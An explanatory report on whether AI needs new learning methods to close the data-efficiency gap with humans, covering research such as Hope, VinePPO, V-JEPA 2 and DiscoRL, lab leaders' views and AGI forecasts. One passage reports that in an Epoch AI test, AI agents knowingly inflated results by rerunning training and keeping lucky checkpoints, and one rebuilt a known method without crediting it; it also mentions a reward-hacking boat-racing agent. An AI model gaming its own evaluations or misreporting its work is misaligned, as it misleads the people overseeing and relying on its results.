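Their model, Hope, has a chain of memory blocks that update at different intervals. One might change its weights every few dozen tokens, the next every few thousand and another every few million. A fast block learns a new fact quickly but soon overwrites it, while a slow one changes only in response to information that keeps recurring. Hope can also adjust its own update rule as it processes text. The theory behind the design treats a network's layers and the algorithm that trains them as memories that compress what they receive and differ mainly in how often they update.

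A version of Hope with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, averaged about 57% on a group of language and common-sense tests. A comparable transformer averaged about 52%, but Google's previous memory model, Titans, scored within half a point of Hope, so the new part of the design added little to ordinary language skill. These tests also give almost no evidence of whether a model could work at a job for a year and keep what it learned, which is the part of the gap Hope is meant to address.

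#### Practice without new weights

Meanwhile, ordinary models have begun to learn from practice. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, published by Epoch AI, reports on a test in which models play a complicated board game ten times. Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of Google's Gemini 4 were the first to improve substantially from the first game to the last. These are released models, so they presumably improve through the text they carry from game to game rather than through changes to their weights. Ten games is a short test, but if this kind of learning keeps getting better, models may need new weights less than the design of Hope implies.

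### Feedback before the end of a task

A value function addresses a different cost, the amount of practice that reinforcement learning takes. Suppose a model gets a four-step problem wrong. Instead of the same penalty for every step, each step's reward can be the change in the estimated chance of success:

| | Chance before | Chance after | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
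| Step 2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| Step 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| Step 4 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |

The update now discourages the third step, where the mistake was, and slightly encourages the two good ones.

The hard part is getting the estimates. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI paid people to make 800,000 judgments of single steps in mathematical solutions. A model trained on these judgments picked the right answer from many attempts on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a model trained only on final answers. However, people can't grade every step of everything a model does, and the experiment used the grades to choose between answers rather than to train the model that wrote them.

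Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues found in *VinePPO* (2024) that the value networks then used with language models were barely better than chance at identifying the best of several next steps. They replaced the network with estimates made by stopping after a step, letting the model finish the problem several times from there, and counting how often it succeeded. If the model succeeds in six of nine attempts from before a step but only one of nine from after it, the step was probably a mistake. With these estimates, training matched the results of the standard method in up to nine times fewer updates and up to three times less time.

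The method needs one-ninth as many updates, nearly a tenfold reduction, but it requires extra practice on the same problems because each estimate takes several more attempts. It also works only where a model can go back and try again. A person who has just offended a customer can't replay the conversation to learn from it, and usually doesn't need to.

DeepSeek tried step-by-step rewards while developing R1 but abandoned them, partly because it is hard to define a step and to judge whether it is right. When Patel raised the difficulty of judging a half-finished line of reasoning, Sutskever answered that this doubt showed a lack of faith in deep learning. Good estimates of whether unfinished reasoning is on track clearly help, but so far nobody has published an efficient way to get them for open-ended work.

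### Predicting abstract states

LeCun has argued since 2022 that machines should learn about the world by prediction, as infants seem to, but should not try to predict every detail. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind, and a model trained to do so will use most of its capacity on such details. His joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead predicts a summary of what will happen.

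V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, learns from video in this way:

1. Software hides large parts of a clip.
2. One network, the encoder, turns the visible parts into lists of numbers.
3. A second network, the predictor, uses them to guess the lists that belong to the hidden parts.
4. A slowly updated copy of the encoder looks at the whole clip and supplies the correct lists. The loss is the distance between these and the guesses.

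The encoder could give every clip the same list, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. The slow copy in the fourth step, which gradient descent doesn't adjust directly, prevents this in practice, but engineers got it to work without deriving it from a theory. In *LeJEPA* (2025), Randall Balestriero and LeCun later worked out mathematically how the lists should be spread to be useful for tasks that aren't specified in advance, and replaced the slow copy with a short term in the loss that enforces that spread.

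#### Results with robots

Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then added less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, so that the model could predict the effects of the arm's movements. The robot is given a picture of the goal. The model predicts the outcomes of many possible movements and selects the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. The robot carries out the first part of that movement, and then the model plans again.

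Researchers tried it on robot arms in two laboratories that had not contributed to the training data. The table compares it with Octo, a model that learned to imitate human operators.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Planning took 16 seconds per movement, compared with about four minutes for a model that generated full video. These are good results for so little robot data. But the researchers had to try several camera positions to find one that worked, whereas a toddler can handle cups from any angle. The researchers also gave the robot pictures of intermediate goals for the longer tasks.

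The method also doesn't save data overall. A million hours of video is more than 60 times the total time a four-year-old has been awake, which is about 16,000 hours. The 62 hours count as fast learning only if the million hours are treated as something like evolution. The same question of what to count arises when a language model learns from its prompt.

#### Two hours of Atari

The strongest evidence that abstract prediction lets a system learn from less experience comes from games. EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Berkeley published in 2021, predicts the abstract state that will follow each action, trains a value function and plans with both. After two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was 109% of that of a human tester who had also played each game for about two hours. DeepMind's original network needed some 500 times as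 much play to do about as well.

That is 2.7 powers of ten, a much larger saving than from any of the methods for text, and with it the machine matched a person who had practised these games for as long. A few games that suit machines account for much of its mean score of 194%, and the person was still ahead in many of the others. Atari games are also small worlds, and the screen shows nearly everything that matters. Even so, a combination of known techniques closed a gap of several hundredfold on these games without any new theory, which is about the best precedent for the engineering explanation.

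### Letting machines search for the method

Researchers could also have a computer search for a better learning method. Junhyuk Oh, David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this for reinforcement learning in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025).

In one method, agents play games and produce, along with each move, a set of extra predictions with no predefined meaning. A second network, which serves as the learning rule, takes in an agent's predictions, actions and rewards and sets targets for the agent to adjust towards. After the agents have trained with this rule for a while, the system calculates how a small change to the rule would have affected their rewards, and adjusts the rule to increase them. This resembles evolution in that an outer process improves how individuals learn.

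DiscoRL, the rule discovered on 57 Atari games, beat every published human-designed rule on those games. It also did better than several leading methods on games not used in the search. The researchers found that some of the extra predictions anticipated important events such as large rewards. As with the steam engine, the method came before the explanation, which is still partial, but in this case the idea itself came from the search and not from a person.

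DiscoRL learns no faster than people. The standard test allows 200 million frames of each game, which at 60 frames a second is about 38 days of continuous play. The search rewarded high scores, and one that rewarded learning from two hours of play might find something different. The search can also improve only what its designers left open, and they had already decided that agents would be neural networks that learn by gradient descent towards targets.

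Q Labs' *Noise* (2026) is a contest to train language models without backpropagation. Q Labs suspects that backpropagation explores possible solutions poorly and that this is why networks need so much data. Its own entry, Dust, adds random noise to the signals inside the network, measures which noise lowers the loss, and adjusts the weights to produce similar changes in the signals. Dust matches backpropagation under the simplest form of gradient descent but performs worse under AdamW, the form developers commonly use. It has not yet been shown to need less data.

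#### Epoch AI's test

AI agents can now write and run their own experiments, so they might find the insight themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this, in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which was published too recently for the models to have seen. In SDPO, a model reviews its attempt alongside feedback, such as an error message, and works out which words it would now choose differently. It then trains towards those choices. Like a value function, this gives the model a training signal for each step rather than a single score at the end.

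Each agent got 3,000 hours of graphics-card time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, it achieved 15%. Most of the method seems to have come from earlier work. Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

Both models then made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the ones that happened to score well. Their notes show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The score of a training run varies by chance, so an agent told to raise it can do so by luck, whereas a proof checker in mathematics accepts only a correct proof.

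Newer models had probably read about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding it from memory, without mentioning where the idea came from, but its version still fell short of the original. Implementing a known idea well was therefore also an obstacle, as it was for the researchers who gave up on backpropagation in the 1990s. This was only one task, and Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than those of a year ago.

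A larger trial had a similar result. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents work on a contest to train a small GPT model efficiently, with the model and data fixed, and recorded about 10,000 runs. The agents were very good at adjusting settings and combining existing methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas. They kept improving only when people supplied new record-setting entries for them to build on.

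## Who expects scaling to suffice and who expects a new method

Most AI researchers have doubted that bigger models would be enough. In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Their answers don't show what they thought was missing, which could have been anything from a better training signal to a new theory of the mind.

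The survey is also old by the field's standards. It came a year before ARC-AGI-3, and before a model had proved any famous conjecture. Researchers' expectations can change quickly. AI Impacts asked thousands of them when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and the answer moved from 2060 in its 2022 survey to 2047 in its 2023 survey.

The heads of laboratories have said more about what they think is missing, but most of them have money riding on the answer.

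### Scaling with small changes will do

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use a lot of compute had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Chess programs that searched through huge numbers of moves beat programs that tried to copy how masters think. In speech and vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones.

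General methods can overtake methods with built-in knowledge because computing keeps getting cheaper. Suppose built-in knowledge helps as much as a tenfold increase in compute, and the compute a researcher can afford doubles every two years. A general method then catches up in less than seven years and keeps improving, while the other method improves only when experts add more knowledge.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written down much the same idea in 2017 as the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He told Patel in *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview, that he still believed it. In his view, clever new techniques matter little compared with seven things: the amount of compute, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working as the model grows, and two factors concerning normalization and numerical stability.

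This list allows for more engineering insights than the name suggests. It would include batch normalization and the choice of predicting the next token. The hypothesis conflicts more clearly with the view that the field needs a new theory.

#### Amodei on the learning gap

Amodei accepts that people learn from much less data than models do. "There is a genuine puzzle here, but it may not matter," he told Patel. He places pretraining somewhere between evolution and human learning, because a model starts from random weights while evolution gives people many of their priors. He places learning from the prompt between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

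Amodei expects training on more varied tasks to make reinforcement learning generalize more broadly, as more varied text did for pretraining. GPT-1 learned from roughly a billion words, mostly fiction, and did not generalize well to other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and did. Developers began reinforcement learning with narrow tasks such as mathematics contests and are now adding many others.

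He also said that scores on these tasks rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time. If ten times as much training takes a model from 50% to 60%, reaching 70% takes another tenfold increase. Scores therefore rise steadily only while developers can keep multiplying the amount of training.

Patel asked why companies pay for practice environments where models learn to use Slack or a web browser if models will soon pick up such skills by themselves. Amodei answered that the aim is variety and that nobody is trying to cover every skill. His answer is reasonable, but it implies that models still need a lot of practice before they learn quickly.

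On continual learning, Amodei saw a good chance of a solution within a year or two. One route is simply to give models longer contexts, which he called an engineering problem rather than a research problem. How far this can go depends on what the model has to remember. A million tokens of text is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read. But a million tokens of live video lasts only about 20 minutes, according to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, an interview from April 2026. Six months at work is about 1,000 hours:

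1,000 hours × 3 million tokens an hour = 3 billion tokens

Standard attention compares every pair of tokens, so a context 3,000 times as long needs 9 million times as many comparisons. A model that learned a job by watching would have to choose what information to keep, and the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that models are not yet good at this.

Anthropic sells models built the way Amodei defends. He says its revenue has grown about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025.

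#### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects current trends to produce very capable AI very soon. In the group's November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

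Their most important evidence is a study of Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks looking at internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had gained about 29 points a year on a combined benchmark score, up from about 15. That is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself now accounts for about 80% of the extra speed:

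1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

So AI would be progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. In August, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. Simple extrapolations of various trends now lead to a superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. In a fuller model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7 figure, the median date is February 2027.

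All this rests heavily on one report about one company. The 80% is a guess, as METR said. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests are, the increase in pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the formula above then gives values from 1.08 to 2.5. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public version of the report leaves out the evidence for this. A combined benchmark score also measures skill, so it could rise quickly even if the models still needed as much data as before.

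The group's record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The group's forecast dates also move a good deal. In the spring, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted "huge weaknesses" in their original method, which extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that models can finish. Nobody knew how long those tasks would have to be to amount to full automation, or whether any length would be enough.

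The forecasters don't sell models, but they argue for a pause in frontier development, and early dates make a pause look more urgent. Their forecast also assumes no pause. Amodei has called for slower development, yet METR's study found Anthropic moving about twice as fast as the year before, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

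### One or two ideas are missing

Hassabis is sure that today's methods will be part of any AGI. He told Y Combinator that the odds were about 50-50 that there are "one or two big ideas left", and he thought there would be no more than two. In January, he had leaned towards thinking new ideas were needed when Kantrowitz (2026) asked him the same question in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*.

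His candidates are continual learning, long-term reasoning, better memory and more consistent performance. On memory, he complained that developers now put everything into the context, including unimportant or wrong information. Even with unlimited space, a model has to find the item that matters for the current decision. The brain seems to handle this partly by replaying important episodes during sleep. In 2013, DeepMind borrowed that idea for its Atari program, which trained repeatedly on stored experience. DeepMind's version was an engineering insight, since programmers could describe it in a sentence and test whether it raised the scores.

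Hassabis also has a test for originality. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo found a move in the board game Go that no expert would have expected, but Hassabis wants a system that could invent Go itself, given only a description such as "rules you can learn in five minutes, but many lifetimes to master". He thinks current models would fail, though he allowed that they might lack only a sufficiently creative person to use them.

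The estimate that "one or two" ideas are missing is a hunch. Hassabis listed four abilities, and nobody has shown that they share a cause. A good rule for what to remember might help with most of them, but if each is a separate problem, there are more than two ideas to find.

Hassabis expects progress to be quick once a method begins to work. In an interview at Stanford co-hosted by McDowell (2026), he called AI "an engineering science" and described how, in DeepMind's first years, its program learned to play Pong from pixels. For months it lost every game 21–0, and Hassabis wondered if the company was 10 or 20 years too early. Then the program won a point, and it was soon winning games. He concluded that researchers can usually improve something once they have a foothold. But the story shows equally well how hard it is to judge progress before then, since the 21–0 losses didn't indicate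 how close the program was to succeeding.

Hassabis has moved his forecast for AGI earlier. In January he put it five to ten years away, and in April around 2030. Later in the year Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reported that Hassabis expected it within two to three years. He may now think that fewer ideas are missing, or he may only expect someone to find them sooner.

A forecast of even odds between scaling and a new method suits Google, which sells large models and also employs one of the biggest groups of AI researchers. Hassabis described Google's ability to pursue scaling and new ideas at the same time as an advantage over competitors.

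#### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever is more confident that something is missing. He told Patel in November 2025 that the field had been in an age of research from roughly 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from roughly 2020 to 2025, and was now returning to research "just with big computers". Companies had liked scaling as a low-risk investment, because they knew that more data and compute would bring some improvement. So everyone did the same thing, until there were "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". Now the supply of text is running out. Sutskever thought that scaling up another hundredfold would make a difference but not transform everything.

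Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, a hundredfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 21%. Past reductions of this size have brought large gains in what models can do, so the modest percentage doesn't show whether scaling will suffice.

Some results from the year since the interview fit poorly with Sutskever's view. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to the maximum in eight months, and models proved conjectures that had been open for decades. No one announced a new learning principle in that time, though companies could have found one and kept it secret. Sutskever also conceded that the line between the ages of scaling and research is blurred. He said that if someone finds a more productive way to use compute, it is unclear whether to call that scaling.

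His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion and had no product. Patel cited estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. A company in that position can win only if ideas matter more than spending. But some of the biggest spenders aren't relying on scale alone. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new designs, according to the publication Transformer.

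### The main approach is wrong

Some well-known researchers think language models are the wrong place to start, and investors have given them a lot of money to try something else. The table lists companies betting on new methods, including Sutskever's. The funding figures come from Transformer, Patel's interview and SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026).

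| Company | Led or founded by | What it is betting on | Reported funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | An undisclosed learning principle | $3 billion |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | Predicting the effects of actions in abstract terms | Over $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Learning from experience without human data | Over $1 billion |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | Models of the physical world | $1 billion |
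| Flourish | Rob Williams and Thomas Reardon | Methods copied from the brain | $500 million |
| Odyssey | Oliver Cameron | Models of the physical world | $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs | Yuan Cao | Language models combined with explicit concepts | $13.5 million |

The total is about $6.8 billion, not much more than the estimate for one year of OpenAI's experiments. So if these companies fail, that will be only weak evidence that no better method exists.

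#### LeCun and world models

LeCun left Meta in 2025, saying that scaling language models would not lead to human-level AI. He wants to combine abstract prediction like V-JEPA 2's with a second system that acts, learns from the consequences and breaks a large goal into smaller steps. Transformer notes that language models are getting better at such planning but are often unreliable on long tasks.

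This approach may need even more data than the one it is meant to replace. Cameron described today's general-purpose world models as "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". To improve as much as GPT-3 did over GPT-2, they would need far more video, ideally filmed from a person's point of view. Some startups are paying people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry.

AMI Labs raised its money without plans to generate revenue. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding".

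#### Silver and learning from experience

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026, argues that a system trained on people's writing may pick up their limits along with their knowledge, and that learning from its own experience can take it beyond those limits. His best evidence is AlphaZero, a 2017 program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Without studying human games, it beat the specialised programs that were then the strongest.

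But AlphaZero needed a lot of experience. It played about 44 million games of chess against itself, roughly 400 times as many as someone who played ten games a day for 30 years. It also had perfect rules to practise with and an exact result at the end of each game, which a person running a hospital does not have. When the measure of success is slightly wrong, a system that learns only from rewards can go badly wrong. In an early OpenAI experiment, programs playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race.

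#### Why Sutton rejects language models

Supporters of scaling often cite Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson". A host of *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, called it "the bible of the field". Yet Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning.

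The two positions are compatible. "The Bitter Lesson" favours methods that keep improving as compute grows, and warns against building in what people already know. People who scale language models point to the first part, since nothing in AI has used more compute. Sutton can point to the second, because a language model gets most of its knowledge from human writing. The essay ends by calling for agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Patel, summarising the objection for Amodei, said that a machine with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and special practice environments to learn how to use Excel, though he warned that Sutton might put it differently.

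Sutton and Javed add the big world hypothesis: the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent learns is only an approximation that it has to keep updating. On this view, fixed weights are a basic mistake, and training on synthetic, model-generated data is also "a big mistake." Sutton said, "All learning is continual," and he finds it strange that the field needs a special term for it.

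The evidence so far is weaker than Sutton's confidence suggests. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, but the published experiments with that method did not test how well a network remembered old tasks. Oak Lab aims to build a model with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

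#### Flourish and the brain

Flourish hopes to find better methods by studying brain tissue directly. It plans to equip a laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, the repeated structures that Byrnes and others suspect run a common learning algorithm. The company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Its main goal is to save energy, since a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much as a brain. Flourish also promises a model that learns continuously and a memory system that reduces the data needed for training.

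A detailed picture of the wiring may not reveal the method. Researchers published a nearly complete map of the neurons of *C. elegans* in 1986, but they still can't use it to fully predict what the worm will do. If Flourish produces excellent images but can't determine what the columns are computing, that would support the view that a theory is missing.

Jeff Bezos provided about a fifth of Flourish's funding, and some of the rest came from GV, an investment arm of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet therefore has a stake both in very large language models and in a company that hopes to replace them.

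### Models may not need to close the gap first

Amodei expects models to do most valuable work even if they don't learn as people do. A model can start work after reading a company's code into its context, whereas a new programmer may need six months to get to know it. He said unfamiliarity with the code is not among the main complaints about Anthropic's coding agent. Models also begin with much broader knowledge than any employee. He thought pretraining, reinforcement learning and learning from the prompt might together be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and gave about even odds of having it within one to three years.

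Patel replied that programming is a special case because the code serves as a written memory of the project, which few other jobs have. He had tried to get models to pick out the best clips from his interviews, and rated their work about seven out of ten. A human editor would improve with months of feedback, he said, but he had no way to teach the model. He also cited a study in which experienced programmers felt faster with AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei answered that the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable, and estimated that coding models were speeding up its work by 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier.

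So a model that can't learn on the job may still do well wherever someone has written down what it needs to know. It will do worse where the knowledge exists only in people's habits and reactions. Nobody has measured what share of work depends on that kind of knowledge.

#### Letting models find the method

A second possibility is that language models will discover the better method themselves. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, a company could soon have thousands of superhuman AI researchers working on sample efficiency, and they might close the learning gap that human researchers had not.

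The direct evidence is discouraging, because agents in the trials by Epoch AI and Prime Intellect were much better at reworking known techniques than at inventing new ones. Most research consists of reworking known techniques, so such agents could speed up a company's research by 1.7 times without producing the one idea that would close the gap with human learning.

The outcome also depends on whether machine learning lacks an engineering insight or a theory. Agents might find an engineering insight by running a very large number of competent experiments, provided that the right change shows some benefit when an agent tries it. To find a theory, they would first have to come up with the concepts, which is closer to creating a new framework than to working well within an existing one.

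### How soon a new idea might come

People who expect a new method often conclude that human-level AI must be far away. Scott Alexander disputes this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably last.

The last idea as big as the transformer was the transformer, nine years ago. Suppose that we are at a random point in the gap between that idea and the next. There is then a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter of the gap. If so, at least three quarters of it has passed, and the time left is at most a third of the time that has gone by:

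9 ÷ 3 = 3 years

In general, if the last such idea came *t* years ago, the chance of another within *s* years is:

chance = s ÷ (s + t)

Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, 16 years ago. The table also includes his most recent landmark, from 2024: models that reason at length before answering.

| Size of idea | Years since the last | 25% chance within | 50% within | 75% within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
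| Reasoning models | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander argues that even someone who thinks AGI needs another idea as big as deep learning should give a 25% chance that it will come in about five years. He concludes that the need for a new idea is no reason to put off worrying about AGI.

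#### Testing the assumptions

The formula's predictions depend on which ideas count as landmarks. On Alexander's list, the last one before deep learning is the multi-layer perceptron of 1967. Someone who applied the formula in 1976, nine years later, would have given even odds that the next landmark would come by 1985. It came in 2010. The formula gave a 79% chance (34 ÷ 43) that it would come sooner, so a wait that long had about a one-in-five chance and doesn't refute the formula. But the list leaves out backpropagation, which arrived in between, and adding it would make the formula look much better. The most recent gaps on the list are the shortest, perhaps because more people now work on AI or because recent ideas always look bigger than they will in 30 years.

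The formula also counts ideas of the right size that wouldn't help close the learning gap. The same formula follows if ideas arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and that assumption can be used to estimate other cases. If only one in three ideas would help, the chance of a helpful one within three years falls from 25% to 10%. If instead the field needs two ideas as big as the transformer, the high end of Hassabis's range, the chance of getting both within three years is about 6% (¼ × ¼), and it reaches 50% after about 22 years.

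Alexander's examples are all engineering insights. If a theory is missing, Leslie Valiant's 1984 exact definition of learning might be a better precedent. That was 42 years ago, so the same formula gives a 25% chance of something comparable within 14 years.

A new idea takes time to become useful. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but Alexander argues that most of this time went on scaling up, and that companies now have enough compute to do that quickly. Boosting and diffusion also took about five years, though, and diffusion was held up mainly by details of the method. However, people are also slow to recognise big ideas, so the next one may already exist. Few people would have listed the transformer as a big idea in 2018.

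Alexander expects ideas to come faster than the formula predicts, because the number of researchers is growing and AI will add to it. But he also argues that companies won't risk a new approach while language models keep improving. If progress stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try out existing proposals. These arguments work against each other, because if the companies with the most compute ignore new approaches until they need them, the proposals will have been through only small tests, which can miss ideas whose value grows with scale.
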